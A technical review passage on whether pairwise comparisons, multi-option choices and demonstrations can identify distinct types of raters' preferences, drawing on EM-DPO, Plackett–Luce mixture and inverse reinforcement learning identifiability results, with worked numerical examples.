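The data determine each rater's reward, up to constants that comparisons can't identify, and the set of rewards that the basis can produce, but not the separate functions or weights. Even the distance between two raters' weights is arbitrary. Multiplying the brevity function by 10 and dividing every rater's brevity weight by 10 changes no prediction, but it makes raters who differ mainly on brevity look nearly identical. Grouping raters by their weights could therefore produce different groups from the same fitted model.

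A penalty on large weights doesn't determine which axes to use, because rotating the coordinates leaves the length of every weight vector unchanged. Shenfeld and colleagues chose axes by convention, ordering them by how much of the variation they explained, and asked GPT-4 to label them. Labels such as "Informal vs. Formal" resembled traits the researchers had given the simulated raters. Eldagla and colleagues instead report quantities that are the same in all coordinates, such as the reward direction shared by the whole population.

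Requiring nonnegative weights that add up to one narrows the choice of basis but may not make it unique. Suppose each rater's reward function is a multiple of b, a reward for brevity, and the multiples range from −1 to 1. The basis functions b and −b fit these raters with weights between 0 and 1, so the raters at the two ends look like pure types. The functions 2b and −2b fit equally well with weights between ¼ and ¾, so no rater looks like a pure type.

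With only one function, the same requirement forces every rater's weight to be 1, so LoRe becomes the pooled model and can't represent opposite tastes. If weights can be negative, a single function can describe both a rater who likes brevity (weight 1) and one who dislikes it (weight −1). Eldagla and colleagues tested this on 60 simulated raters who often wanted opposite things. With one function, LoRe predicted 50.9 percent of held-out comparisons correctly, while the signed version predicted 89.0 percent. LoRe reached 88.8 percent with two functions, as we'd expect if the second acted as the negative of the first.

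Signed weights are hard to estimate when a rater has given few answers. If a new rater picks the short reply four times out of four, the likelihood keeps rising as the weight on brevity grows, so the maximum-likelihood estimate is infinite. LoRe avoids this because its weights can't go above 1. A method with signed weights needs a penalty on large weights to keep the estimate finite, and with only four answers, the estimate depends heavily on the penalty strength the developer chooses.

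## Whether comparisons can reveal the types

Methods that sort raters into types, or give them weights on a shared basis, have to infer differences between people from their choices, which may not be enough to determine those differences. A quantity is identifiable if unlimited data of the kind collected would fit only one value of it. If two different populations of raters would produce the same votes, collecting more votes of that kind can't show which population is real.

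### Opposite tastes that cancel

Suppose that a rater's reward is a weighted sum of a reply's features, and let X be the difference in features between two replies. Half the raters have weights b, the other half have weights −b, and each rater judges a single pair. Because σ(−t) = 1 − σ(t), the share who pick the first reply is

½σ(b·X) + ½σ(−b·X) = ½σ(b·X) + ½[1 − σ(b·X)] = ½

This is true for every pair, so the votes look the same as if every rater had tossed a coin. Chidambaram and colleagues use this example to prove that one binary comparison per person doesn't identify the distribution of tastes. The votes don't reveal how strong the tastes are either, since doubling b leaves every rate at one half.

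The groups don't have to be equal for this to happen. If 60 percent of raters have weights b and 40 percent have −b, the first reply's share is

0.6σ(b·X) + 0.4[1 − σ(b·X)] = 0.4 + 0.2σ(b·X)

If 60 percent of raters have weights b and 40 percent have the opposite weights, −b, they choose the first option as often as a population in which 20 percent have weights b and 80 percent are indifferent. In both cases the share is 0.2σ(b·X) + 0.8 × ½. If b is a taste for brevity, a developer who assumed the second population would see no harm in making every reply short, but 40 percent of raters in the first population would object.

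*Nonparametric estimation in random coefficients binary choice models* (2009) describes in general what binary choices cannot reveal. Let f(b) be the density of people with weights b. The paper splits f into an odd part, [f(b) − f(−b)]/2, and an even part, [f(b) + f(−b)]/2, and shows that choice rates contain no information about the even part. Choice rates can reveal how many more people have one taste than its exact opposite, but not how many people have each. In the example, the difference is 20 percent of people. The other 80 percent could be indifferent or divide equally between any opposite tastes.

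### Asking the same person twice

Rater identifiers help because they show whether a person's answers are consistent. Suppose half the raters prefer the short reply in a pair, half prefer the long one, and each picks their preferred reply with probability 0.8. If the developer asks each rater about the pair twice, the two answers agree with probability

0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68

Indifferent raters would agree with themselves only half the time.

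Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, turn this into a general formula. Code a vote for the first reply as +1 and a vote for the second as −1, and let m be one rater's average vote on the pair. If the rater's two votes Y and Y′ are independent given that rater's tastes, the expected value of YY′ for that rater is m². Averaging over raters and subtracting the square of the overall average gives

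Cov(Y, Y′) = E[m²] − (E[m])² = Var(m)

The covariance between repeated answers therefore equals the variance of lasting tastes on that pair. In the example, m is 0.6 or −0.6, so the variance is 0.36, and the covariance is also 0.68 − 0.32 = 0.36. An equivalent method is to subtract the rate at which one rater contradicts their own earlier answer from the rate at which two different raters disagree. In the example, this is 0.50 − 0.32 = 0.18, which is half the variance.

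A rater's answers to the same comparison need to be independent, because a rater who remembers the first answer and repeats it to seem consistent will produce high agreement even without a lasting preference.

Saravanan and colleagues also consider raters who would have said "neither" but had to choose. An even split could come from noisy raters, from opposed camps, or from people who found the replies equally good and guessed. To measure all three, the developer needs repeated answers, which separate the camps from the other two cases, and an option to abstain, which shows how many raters prefer not to choose.

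Repeating one question still leaves some doubt about what the types are. Suppose that 18 percent of raters always pick the short reply, 18 percent always pick the long one, and 64 percent choose at random. Two answers from the same rater then agree with probability 0.36 + 0.64 × 0.5, or 0.68, the same as in the population with two types. Asking three times doesn't help, because all three answers match 52 percent of the time in both populations. The populations first differ with four answers, which all match 41 percent of the time with two types and 44 percent with three.

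Answers to different questions are informative too, since a rater who picked a short reply to one prompt is more likely to pick a short reply to the next if tastes last. The average vote of a rater with weights β is

tanh(β·X/2) = (β·X)/2 − (β·X)³/24 + …

This series has only odd powers, so single votes can reveal the average of the weights and their third moments, but never their variances. Now take two votes from the same rater, on pairs with feature differences X and X′. Their product has the average

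tanh(β·X/2) tanh(β·X′/2) = (β·X)(β·X′)/4 − …

which has only even powers, and whose leading term reveals the variances and covariances of the weights. Between them, single votes and products of two votes can reveal all the moments. Under mild conditions on how tastes and features vary, which the next theorem also uses, the moments determine the whole distribution.

Two answers per person are enough, in principle, for binary comparisons to identify the distribution of tastes. Chidambaram and colleagues are wrong to state that no finite number of answers per person is enough, because their proof covers only the case of one answer each.

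They also show that many binary answers can identify each person's own weights. If p is a rater's probability of picking the first reply, then β·X = log[p/(1 − p)], and enough sufficiently different pairs give a system of equations with one solution. With 4,096 features, learning each rater's weights separately takes at least 4,096 different pairs per rater, but learning how tastes are distributed in the population takes far fewer answers from each person.

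### Choosing among three replies

Developers who can't link answers to raters can instead ask raters to pick the best of three replies. Suppose a short, a medium and a long reply have rewards of 2.2, 0 and −2.2 for half the raters, and −2.2, 0 and 2.2 for the other half. By the softmax formula, a rater in the first group picks them with probabilities of about 0.89, 0.10 and 0.01. Over both groups, the shares are about 45, 10 and 45 percent, whereas indifferent raters would pick each reply a third of the time. Developers can therefore use the pooled votes to distinguish this mix of types from indifferent raters, because few raters of either type pick the medium reply.

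The difference comes from the curvature of the choice formula. If opposite tastes are equally common, they change the average choice rate only if their effects don't fully cancel. For small differences in reward, the remaining effect depends on the second derivative of the choice probability p with respect to a reply's reward, which is p(1 − p)(1 − 2p). This derivative is zero for two equal replies, where p is ½, and 2/27 for three, where p is ⅓.

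Fox, Kim and colleagues (2012), in *The random coefficients logit model is identified*, proved a general theorem for this kind of choice. Chidambaram and colleagues apply it to language models. Suppose raters choose by the softmax formula, and their rewards are weighted sums of known features. The distribution of weights is then identifiable, with no assumption about its shape or the number of types, if four conditions hold:

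1. Each rater picks the best of at least three replies. One pick per rater is enough if the number of raters is unlimited.
2. The replies' features vary over an open set that includes zero. In practice, the replies have to differ at least slightly in every feature, and in every combination of features. If the longer replies in the dataset were always warmer too, the votes couldn't separate a taste for length from a taste for warmth.
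3. Raters' weights are independent of those features, so what people want has no bearing on which prompts and replies they see. This extends EM-DPO's assumption about prompts to the replies as well.
4. Very strong tastes are rare enough. If mₗ is the average of ‖β‖ˡ, every mₗ must be finite and the sum of mₗ^(−1/l) over all l must be infinite. Normal, uniform and exponential distributions satisfy this condition, as does any finite number of types.

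Small differences between replies are enough to satisfy the second condition, whereas related proofs had required some feature to vary over a very wide range. The condition is still an idealization, because text is discrete and so the features of actual replies can't fill an open set.

The softmax assumption may be a bigger problem. It implies that adding a third reply never changes one rater's odds between the first two. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) note in their survey, *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, that critics find this too restrictive and often cite a paradox about red and blue buses. The equivalent for chatbots is a choice among one long reply and two nearly identical short ones. An indifferent rater might first choose at random between short and long, and so pick the long reply half the time instead of the third that softmax predicts. An analyst who relied on the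 theorem would infer differences in taste from departures like this one, and so could mistake a failure of the softmax formula for a difference between people.

The theorem also concerns the population, not its individual members. A developer could learn that a third of raters want short replies and still be unsure whether a rater who gave only one answer is among them.

### An experiment with two and three options

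Chidambaram and colleagues tested the theory on simulated raters with opposite personalities. They used 990 short phrases that describe people, such as "act wild and crazy". Each phrase scores −1, 0 or 1 on one of five traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. The three personalities had these weights on the traits:

| Personality | Share | Weights |
|---|---|---|
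| P1 | 30% | (3, 0, 2, 0, −2.5) |
| P2 | 30% | (−3, 0, −2, 0, 2.5) |
| P3 | 40% | (0, 2, 0, 2, 0) |

P2 is the exact opposite of P1. Each simulated rater answered one question by choosing the phrase that best fitted their personality. One version offered two phrases and the other offered three. The researchers compared EM-DPO with the same alternatives and on the same two measures as in their experiment with four countries.

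| Method | Margin, P1 | Margin, P2 | Margin, P3 | Accuracy, P1 | Accuracy, P2 | Accuracy, P3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EM-DPO, two options | 0.116 | 0.134 | 0.585 | 0.515 | 0.550 | 0.651 |
| EM-DPO, three options | 0.152 | 0.423 | 0.729 | 0.584 | 0.584 | 0.634 |
| Text clusters, two options | 0.222 | 0.223 | 0.546 | 0.544 | 0.547 | 0.584 |
| Text clusters, three options | 0.246 | 0.257 | 0.688 | 0.560 | 0.562 | 0.591 |
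| Single model | 0.031 | 0.020 | 0.228 | 0.532 | 0.512 | 0.666 |
| Known personalities | 0.977 | 1.226 | 0.696 | 0.760 | 0.773 | 0.710 |

Using three options raised EM-DPO's margin for all three personalities. It also raised accuracy by about 7 points for P1 and 3 points for P2, but lowered it by nearly 2 points for P3. The single model was more accurate than either version of EM-DPO on P3, and text clusters had larger margins on P1. The paper's summary, that EM-DPO with three options did best on both measures, omits these exceptions.

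The cancellation result explains the pattern for P3. With two options, the votes of P1 and P2 cancel, so the overall rate for a pair is 0.3 + 0.4σ(β₃·X), where β₃ is P3's weights. These rates put the options in the same order as P3's preferences. A single model can therefore learn what P3 wants even though 60 percent of the raters are of other types, and P3 has little to gain from a third option.

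The gains for P1 and P2 fit the theory, but they could also come from the extra information in each answer, since someone who picks one phrase out of three has rejected two. Text clustering also did better with three options, although it doesn't use a choice model to sort the raters. Adding more raters or questions to the two-option condition would have helped to separate the explanations.

Even with three options, EM-DPO was only 58 percent accurate for P1 and P2, compared with about 77 percent for models trained on known personalities. The theorem shows that unlimited data would determine the types, but not that an algorithm will find them from one answer per person.

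### A fixed number of types

An analyst who is willing to assume exactly two types needs less from the data. Suppose there are n replies to one prompt, and the developer knows how often raters prefer each reply to each other one. That makes n(n − 1)/2 rates. Each type has a reward for every reply, but only differences matter, so there are n − 1 unknowns per type, plus one for the first type's share:

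| Replies | Pairwise rates | Unknowns with two types |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 7 |
| 5 | 10 | 9 |
| 6 | 15 | 11 |

Four replies give fewer equations than unknowns, so the rates can't determine the types. Five give enough equations, but a system of nonlinear equations can still have several solutions.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *On the Identifiability of Mixtures of Ranking Models*, proved that five replies are enough in nearly all cases. They rewrote the equations as polynomials and used algebra software to check one numerical example, whose only solutions were the true types and the same types with their labels swapped. A result from algebraic geometry extends this to all possible rewards and shares, except for a set of measure zero, which a random draw from any continuous distribution would miss with probability one. Statisticians call this generic identifiability. Each further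 reply adds two unknowns, which the analyst can almost always find by solving linear equations.

Zhang and colleagues describe one exception, with two populations of raters. In the first, half the raters like replies 1 and 2 and the other half dislike both. In the second, half like reply 1 and dislike reply 2, and the other half feel the reverse. Everyone is neutral about the remaining replies. If all the likes and dislikes are equally strong, raters in both populations prefer each reply to any other half the time, so the votes don't show whether people who like reply 1 tend to like or dislike reply 2.

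Another exception can arise even when the types don't have opposite tastes. Suppose everyone considers all the replies equally good except for one special reply. We can then learn only one number from the pairwise votes, how often the special reply beats an ordinary one. But with two types, there are three unknowns: the special reply's reward for each type and the share of the first type. Many combinations of these values produce the same win rate, however many ordinary replies there are.

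Larger choice sets add equations. Picks from sets of three show how often the special reply beats two others at once, and picks from sets of four give a third number, how often it beats three others. Zhao and Xia (2019), in *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models from Structured Partial Orders*, proved that picks from sets of two, three and four always identify two types, but picks from sets of at most three do not always do so.

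Their results, like those of Zhao, Piech and Xia (2016), in *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models*, use the Plackett–Luce model, which extends the softmax to rankings. A rater picks the best reply from the full set by the softmax formula, then the best of those remaining, and so on. The table shows when various kinds of data identify two types:

| Data | In every case | Outside a set of measure zero |
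|---|---|---|
| Votes on pairs | No | Yes, with at least 5 replies |
| Picks from sets of three | No | Yes, with at least 4 replies |
| Picks from sets of two, three and four | Yes, with at least 4 replies | Yes |
| Full rankings | Yes, with at least 4 replies | Yes |

The second row is consistent with the theorem of Fox and colleagues, under which choices among three options are always enough. The theorem assumes that features vary continuously, so the developer can change the special reply slightly and collect a new rate each time. A fixed list of replies limits the number of rates.

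Zhao and colleagues proved that full rankings of m replies fail to identify some populations of K types whenever m ≤ 2K − 1. If m ≥ 6 and K ≤ ⌊(m − 2)/2⌋!, the types are generically identifiable. For example, rankings of ten replies can fail to identify six types in special cases, but generically identify up to 24.

These limits affect an earlier published study, which divided Irish voters into four blocs using their rankings of five candidates. Five is below the limit of seven for four types, and the generic result requires at least six candidates. Zhao and colleagues warn that a different set of blocs might fit the ballots equally well, though they don't show that one does.

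### Whether the exceptions matter

A model can be both "not identifiable" and "generically identifiable", because generic identifiability allows rare counterexamples and a single counterexample is enough to make a model not identifiable. In practice, it matters whether real raters are likely to be among these exceptions, which depends on whether they form a few exact types.

Choice rates can reveal the share of people with each taste minus the share with the opposite taste. If no two types are exact opposites and nobody is entirely indifferent, these differences equal the types' shares and add up to 100 percent, so everyone is accounted for. With only two or three types, two are very unlikely to have exactly opposite weights on thousands of features.

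When tastes vary continuously, some raters will commonly have opposite tastes. Suppose raters' weights on brevity follow a normal distribution with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, so about 16 percent of raters dislike brevity. The same votes would arise if nobody disliked brevity, 32 percent of raters were indifferent, and the rest liked it to varying degrees. The votes fit both accounts, so an analyst who assumes a normal distribution will get 16 percent only because of that assumption. Chidambaram and colleagues expect real preferences to be continuous, so the generic result offers limited reassurance about single, anonymous comparisons.

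### How much data it would take

Identifiability assumes that the developer knows every rate exactly, and a population close to an exception may need a huge sample. For example, if two equal groups have exactly opposite rewards and each reward is shifted at random by up to 0.02, the types almost certainly become identifiable from five replies. But the shifts change the difference between any two of a group's rewards by at most 0.04, and the logistic curve's slope is never above ¼, so every rate stays within 0.01 of one half. A developer would need 2,500 votes on a pair just to reduce the standard error to 0.01, and the evidence about the types lies in the pattern of even smaller differences among the rates.

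Standard RLHF data typically have only two replies per prompt, which gives one preference rate for three unknowns, so a developer has to assume that rewards depend on features shared across prompts. Collecting five replies per prompt would not fully solve the problem, because without rater identifiers the developer still has to match the two types found for one prompt with the two found for the next. If 70 percent of raters belong to one type, the developer can match the types by their shares, but if the types are equally common, the votes provide no way to match them.

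Repeated answers are easier to use, and Saravanan and colleagues calculate how many are needed to guarantee a correct choice between personalizing, treating disagreement as noise, and asking for more information. Their decision rule compares lasting disagreement and the share of would-be abstainers with chosen cutoffs. If both are at least 0.1 from their cutoffs, a 95 percent guarantee for one pair takes about 15,300 repeated pairs of answers, 61,300 ordinary votes and 960 votes with an option to abstain. These bounds are very cautious. In simulations where the distance from the cutoffs was at least 0.13, the method became reliable with 512 ordinary votes and no more than 64 of each of the other kinds, which is still far more than developers usually collect on one pair.

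Theory offers less guidance for mixtures. Zhang and colleagues leave open how many votes it takes to estimate two Bradley–Terry types, whether an algorithm can do so in a reasonable time, and whether their result extends to more than two types. Fang and colleagues say that methods for estimating such mixtures are mostly empirical because the likelihood can have several peaks.

*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) generated choices from known Bradley–Terry mixtures and tested whether its algorithm could recover the true values from those choices. It did in most settings, but failed when noise dominated, whatever the number of types, and when there were many types with highly correlated scores. Different types of chatbot raters could easily have correlated scores, since people who disagree about length or tone may still agree that a reply should be accurate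 and answer the question.

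## Whether demonstrations can reveal the types

A demonstration usually contains many choices by one person, which makes types easier to detect than in single, anonymous votes. But unlike in comparisons, people giving demonstrations may take an action for what it makes possible later. An analyst therefore has to sort the unlabeled behavior into policies and also infer the reward behind each one, which remains uncertain even if the sorting is perfect.

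### Sorting behavior into policies

Suppose half of all drivers take the highway on 90 percent of their trips and the other half on 30 percent. An analyst who sees one trip per driver learns only that 60 percent of trips use the highway. Seeing two trips per driver also reveals that 45 percent of drivers take it both times. Other pairs of types fit those two numbers equally well. For example, a fifth of drivers might never take the highway while the rest take it 75 percent of the time.

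A third trip settles the question if there are exactly two types. The two types' probabilities are the roots of some quadratic equation, so there are numbers c and d for which each type's probability p satisfies

p² = cp − d, and therefore p³ = cp² − dp

Let m₁, m₂ and m₃ be the shares of drivers who take the highway on one trip out of one, two out of two, and three out of three. Averaging both equations over drivers gives

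m₂ = cm₁ − d

m₃ = cm₂ − dm₁

Here the shares are 0.6, 0.45 and 0.378, so c is 1.2 and d is 0.27. The equation p² = 1.2p − 0.27 has the solutions 0.9 and 0.3, which are the two types. In the same way, 2K − 1 choices per person are enough to identify K types in a situation that never changes.

Changing situations can reduce the number of choices needed to identify the types. Kasahara and Shimotsu (2009), in *Nonparametric Identification of Finite Mixture Models of Dynamic Discrete Choices*, showed that three periods per person can be enough for more than two types, because each sequence of situations gives the analyst new equations. There have to be at least as many situations as types, and the types have to respond to them differently enough, which rules out a type that is exactly halfway between two others in every situation. The proof doesn't assume a softmax or any other formula for choices,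 so it identifies policies without involving rewards.

Three periods are enough only if a person's choice depends on the current situation alone and the situation changes by the same rule for every type. Otherwise, a driver who takes the highway today because they took it yesterday could look like someone with a lasting taste for highways, and six periods are needed. In an earlier working paper, *Nonparametric Identification and Estimation of Finite Mixture Models of Dynamic Discrete Choices*, Kasahara and Shimotsu (2006) explain that the analyst can select people who were in the same situation and made the same choice in periods 1, 3 and 5. If only the latest period affects the next one, periods 2, 4 and 6 then provide three separate observations of each person's type.

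These results assume an unlimited number of people. Kausik, Tan and Tewari (2022), in *Learning Mixtures of Markov Chains and MDPs*, give an algorithm with guarantees for finite data. For each trajectory, it estimates what tends to follow each action, then clusters the trajectories by the distance between their estimates. Ignoring constants and logarithms, it sorts every trajectory correctly when there are K²S trajectories, each K^(3/2) times as long as the mixing time. S is the number of states, and the mixing time is roughly how long it takes for the starting state to stop affecting where the process is.

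The constants depend heavily on how different the types are. For every pair of types, some action in some state must be common under both but lead to next states with different probabilities. Halving this difference in probabilities means the guarantee requires trajectories about 64 times as long and 256 times as many of them, although Kausik and colleagues describe these figures as conservative. In their test, with 1,000 trajectories on an 8 × 8 grid, the method sorted 96.6 percent correctly on average, compared with 73.2 percent for EM from random starts. Its errors dropped sharply once trajectories were 60 to 70 steps long, nearly three times the mixing time.

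Both types in that test followed the same policy, but their actions had different effects on the grid. In reward learning, people usually act in the same world but choose differently. The guarantee for decision processes doesn't cover this case. The guarantee for Markov chains, which have no actions, could cover it if the analyst treated each state-action pair as a single state, because the probability of each next pair depends on the policy. The number of trajectories required would then grow with the number of pairs.

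Zhu, Fang and Zheng (2026), in *TRAIL-IRL*, prove that long enough trajectories can identify types that differ in their rewards. Their model has S states, K rewards and H temperatures, where the temperature is the softmax scale σ and controls how random the choices are. Trajectories of at least 2KHS − 1 steps identify the whole model, given a convention for choosing among equivalent rewards. They applied the model to the autumn migration of white storks, using a map with 7,893 cells as the states, and selected four rewards and three temperatures. For a model of that size, the theorem requires 189,431 daily moves per trajectory, but the storks' records average 74. Shorter records may be enough, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

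Collecting more trajectories can't fully make up for each one being short. In simulations with ten-step trajectories, Zhu and colleagues found that adding trajectories improved the estimated rewards but hardly helped classify a new trajectory, which still contained only ten actions.

### Different rewards, the same policy

Suppose the sorting has worked and the analyst knows one type's policy exactly. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, describe every reward that could have produced it. Under the softmax, σ log π(a | s) equals Q(s, a) − V(s). Writing out Q and solving for the reward gives

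r(s, a) = σ log π(a | s) + v(s) − β Σₛ′ p(s′ | s, a) v(s′)

Cao and colleagues prove that for any list of numbers v, one per state, there is a reward for which π is the best policy and v is the value function. Knowing the policy therefore still leaves one free number per state in the reward.

For example, a person might be either at home or at a shop, and decide every hour whether to stay or go to the other place. The discount factor β is 0.5 and σ is 1.

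| Action | Reward A | Reward B |
|---|---|---|
| Stay home | 0 | 0 |
| Go to the shop | 0 | −1 |
| Stay at the shop | 0 | 1 |
| Go home | 0 | 2 |

Suppose two people with different rewards, A and B, each toss a coin every hour to decide whether to stay where they are or move between home and a shop. The person with reward A doesn't care about anything. For the person with reward B, being at the shop is worth 2 more than being at home, or 1 more after an hour's discounting. Going to the shop gives 1 less immediate reward than staying at home, and going home gives 1 more than staying at the shop, so the discounted advantage of being at the shop exactly offsets the difference in both places. The two people would look like one type however long we watched them.

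This wouldn't matter to an analyst who only wanted to imitate them. But their behavior could diverge if the environment changed, and Cao and colleagues emphasize that predicting such changes requires the actual reward. Researchers often choose one of the possible rewards by convention. Zhu and colleagues require a weighted average of the rewards in each state to be zero, and *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) provides error guarantees for a choice based on least squares. Setting v to zero everywhere is simpler but assumes that the demonstrator ignores the future, an assumption that Cao and colleagues argue many methods tacitly make.

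### Adding a second expert

Cao and colleagues also proved that a second expert can remove the ambiguity. The two experts must have the same reward, but different discount factors or environments that respond differently to their actions. If these differ enough, the two policies determine the reward up to an added constant.

Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned this into a condition that an analyst can check. Writing the reward formula for each expert and setting the two equal gives one linear equation for each action in each state. The unknowns are the two value functions, v₁ and v₂, with S numbers each. Let Pᵢₐ be the matrix of transition probabilities for expert i and action a. The reward is identifiable up to a constant exactly when the matrix made by stacking the blocks

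[ I − β₁P₁ₐ   I − β₂P₂ₐ ]

for all actions has rank 2S − 1. It can't have rank 2S because of the constant.

In the shop example, let the patient expert have a discount factor of 0.5 and the impatient one a discount factor of 0. Both have reward B. The matrix is

| Action | v₁(home) | v₁(shop) | v₂(home) | v₂(shop) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay home | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Stay at the shop | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
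| Go to the shop | 1 | −0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Go home | −0.5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The third row minus the first equals the second minus the fourth, and the rows have no other linear dependency. The rank is therefore 3, which is 2S − 1, so the two policies determine the reward.

We can also find it by hand. At home, the impatient expert goes to the shop only 27 percent of the time, so the reward for going is 1 less than for staying. At the shop, this expert goes home 73 percent of the time, so the reward for going home is 1 more than for staying. The patient expert leaves home half the time despite the lower reward for going, so being at the shop must be worth 2 more than being at home. The discounted future accounts for only 1 of that advantage, so the reward for staying at the shop must be 1 more than for staying home. These differences give reward B, up to a constant.

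Rolland and colleagues generated 100 random problems with 18 states and five actions, and all of them had the required rank of 35. They also recovered the reward on a grid with 100 squares from two experts who differed either in how often their moves went astray or in their discount factors. The experts in these tests followed the theory exactly. With real data, the analyst has to estimate the policies and transition probabilities, and small errors can change a matrix's rank. If the two environments were nearly identical, the solution would also be very sensitive to such errors.

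We can't identify the reward from any number of experts if part of the state, such as the weather, changes regardless of what anyone does. Adding 100 to every reward on rainy days wouldn't change anybody's behavior, so we can't learn from behavior whether people like rain. Rolland and colleagues found this problem in a 400-state simulation of a firm whose productivity changed on its own. The rank was 552 instead of the required 799. When they assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of three known features, two experts were enough to identify it exactly.

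An analyst may also be able to predict behavior in a new environment without knowing the full reward. This works when observing another expert in that environment would not rule out any more rewards. In a grid with wind, the reward was never identifiable, but demonstrations from four experts who faced different wind patterns were enough to train an optimal policy for a new pattern.

### Who shares a reward?

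The second expert helps only if both experts have the same reward, but models of types are used because people's rewards may differ. Suppose the patient person in the example actually has reward A and the impatient person has reward B. The patient person still chooses the shop half the time and home half the time, and the impatient person still goes to the shop 27 percent of the time and home 73 percent. An analyst who assumes a shared reward would again infer reward B, which would fit both people's choices perfectly, and would wrongly conclude that the patient person likes being at the shop.

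Larger problems give more chances to notice the mistake. The grid with 100 squares and four actions gives 400 equations with a rank of only 199, so two people with unrelated rewards would usually produce equations with no solution. But the equations could also have no solution because the analyst has the wrong discount factors, or because one person chooses more randomly than the other.

Sorting people by policy can't establish who shares a reward. It can separate two people who want the same thing but differ in patience, and it groups people whose different rewards lead to the same policy. Rolland and colleagues suggest following one person through a change in the environment as an alternative to observing several experts, which avoids having to match people by reward. This requires assuming that the person's reward stayed the same, and models in which rewards switch over time give reason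 to doubt that.

### What can pass for a difference in reward

Cao and colleagues' formula works for any discount factor and transition probabilities the analyst assumes. An analyst who places no restrictions on the reward function can therefore fit any softmax policy perfectly, even when those assumptions are wrong, so a good fit in one environment is not evidence that the analyst has understood how the person plans.

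Two people with the same reward can follow different policies in the same environment if one is patient and the other is impatient. An analyst who assumes a discount factor of 0.5 for both can explain the difference only by giving them different rewards. The model then has two types, although the people differ only in patience. Mistaken beliefs have the same effect. A driver who thinks a bridge is closed will avoid it, and an analyst who knows it is open will infer that the driver dislikes bridges.

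The stork example shows that a difference in inferred rewards can be hard to interpret. With each additional year of age, a stork was 10.8 percentage points more likely to belong to the type that stays in the north and 5.5 points less likely to belong to one that migrates southwest. Zhu and colleagues describe the types as migratory preferences, but they also cite evidence that adult storks outcompete young ones for food at landfills, which would mean that young birds leave because they can't get enough to eat in the north. The model assumes that every bird faces the same environment, so it would represent that lack of food as a preference for leaving.

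Zhu and colleagues designed the model to separate rewards from differences in consistency. They prove that a mixture with a single temperature can't reproduce one with several temperatures, even with as many components. The proof depends on their requirement that all rewards have the same size. Multiplying a reward and its temperature by the same number leaves the policy unchanged, so a model with one temperature and rewards of different sizes could reproduce the same behavior. That model would describe four rewards at three temperatures as up to twelve separate types. The crossed model has the advantage that it groups the types that share a reward.

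A demonstrator with a high temperature may still be skilled. Storks with higher temperatures tended to be further ahead on the migration route, and Zhu and colleagues connect this to earlier findings that leading birds circle irregularly while they search for rising air. The apparent noise may be exploration that the reward function leaves out.

Different data would help to separate each of these explanations from a difference in reward:

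| What differs | How it can look like a taste | Data that would help |
|---|---|---|
| Belief | A driver avoids a bridge they think is closed | Choices before and after the driver learns it is open |
| Skill | A driver avoids narrow streets because they scrape the car there | Results of each attempt, and choices after training |
| Discounting | A driver refuses a detour today that would save time all week | Choices between the same benefits at different delays |
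| Available actions | A driver without a toll pass never uses the toll road | A record of each driver's options, and choices after getting a pass |
| Consistency | A driver often takes a road they like less | Repeated choices as a known price changes |

Skill is easier to detect than belief because it affects what happens after an action. If one group of drivers scrapes the car more often on the same streets, the methods for types with different transitions can use that difference. A false belief may leave no such evidence, since a driver who wrongly thinks the bridge is closed may never try it and find out that it is open.

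Prices give rewards a common unit, which helps show how consistently people choose. Suppose two drivers each take a toll road half the time when it costs $3. When the price falls to $2, one takes it almost always and the other only slightly more often. Both value the road's advantage at $3, but the first chooses more consistently. Comparing their consistency this way assumes that a dollar matters equally to both, which may not be true if one is much richer.

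## Testing for stable differences between raters

In theory, repeated choices can separate a lasting taste from inconsistency. Whether the people who rate chatbots have detectable lasting tastes is an empirical question, and it is hard to answer because chance alone makes raters look different.

### How much spread chance produces

Suppose each rater judges 20 pairs of a short and a long reply. If everyone picks the short reply with probability 0.5, some raters will still pick it 13 times and others 7 times. The standard deviation of the raters' rates will be √(0.5 × 0.5/20), or about 0.11. If half the raters pick the short reply with probability 0.2 and the other half with probability 0.8, the standard deviation will be about 0.31. In general, with n answers per rater,

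variance of observed rates = Var(p) + E[p(1 − p)]/n

where p is a rater's true rate. Lasting differences produce the first term and chance produces the second. For the two types, the terms are 0.09 and 0.008. With one answer per rater, the total is 0.25 in both populations, so the spread reveals nothing.

The formula treats all pairs as alike, but a rater given questions that call for short answers would have a high rate of choosing the shorter reply without any general preference for brevity. To correct for this, the analyst randomly reassigns the votes on each pair of replies among the raters who judged it. Every pair keeps its vote total and every rater keeps the same list of pairs, but the shuffle removes any connection between one rater's answers. The analyst shuffles 1,000 times and counts how often the raters' rates are at least as spread out in the shuffled data as in the real data.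 If that happens fewer than 50 times, the differences between raters are significant at the 5 percent level.

Shuffling works only if several people judge the same pair. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) reports that PRISM has one rater per prompt, whereas the paper's own dataset, Community Alignment, has 2,582 prompts with at least ten raters each. A significant result may also reflect differences in care rather than taste. If careful raters pick the better reply 90 percent of the time and careless ones pick at random, the two groups will consistently differ in how often they side with the majority.

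### Comparing two groups

Rastogi, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2020), in *Two-Sample Testing on Ranked Preference Data and the Role of Modeling Assumptions*, designed a test for whether two known groups have the same preferences. Suppose each group casts k votes on a pair, and the first reply gets X votes from one group and Y from the other. Up to a constant, the pair contributes

X(X − 1)/[k(k − 1)] + Y(Y − 1)/[k(k − 1)] − 2XY/k²

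to the test statistic. On average, this equals the squared difference between the groups' true rates. Squaring the difference between the observed rates would give a positive number on average even for identical groups.

The formula needs at least two votes per pair from each group. Rastogi and colleagues prove that with only one, no test can work reliably unless it assumes something about how the pairs are related. Suppose one group tosses a coin on every pair, while the other has a firm preference on every pair, but which item it prefers varies unpredictably from pair to pair. With one vote per pair, both groups' votes look like coin tosses.

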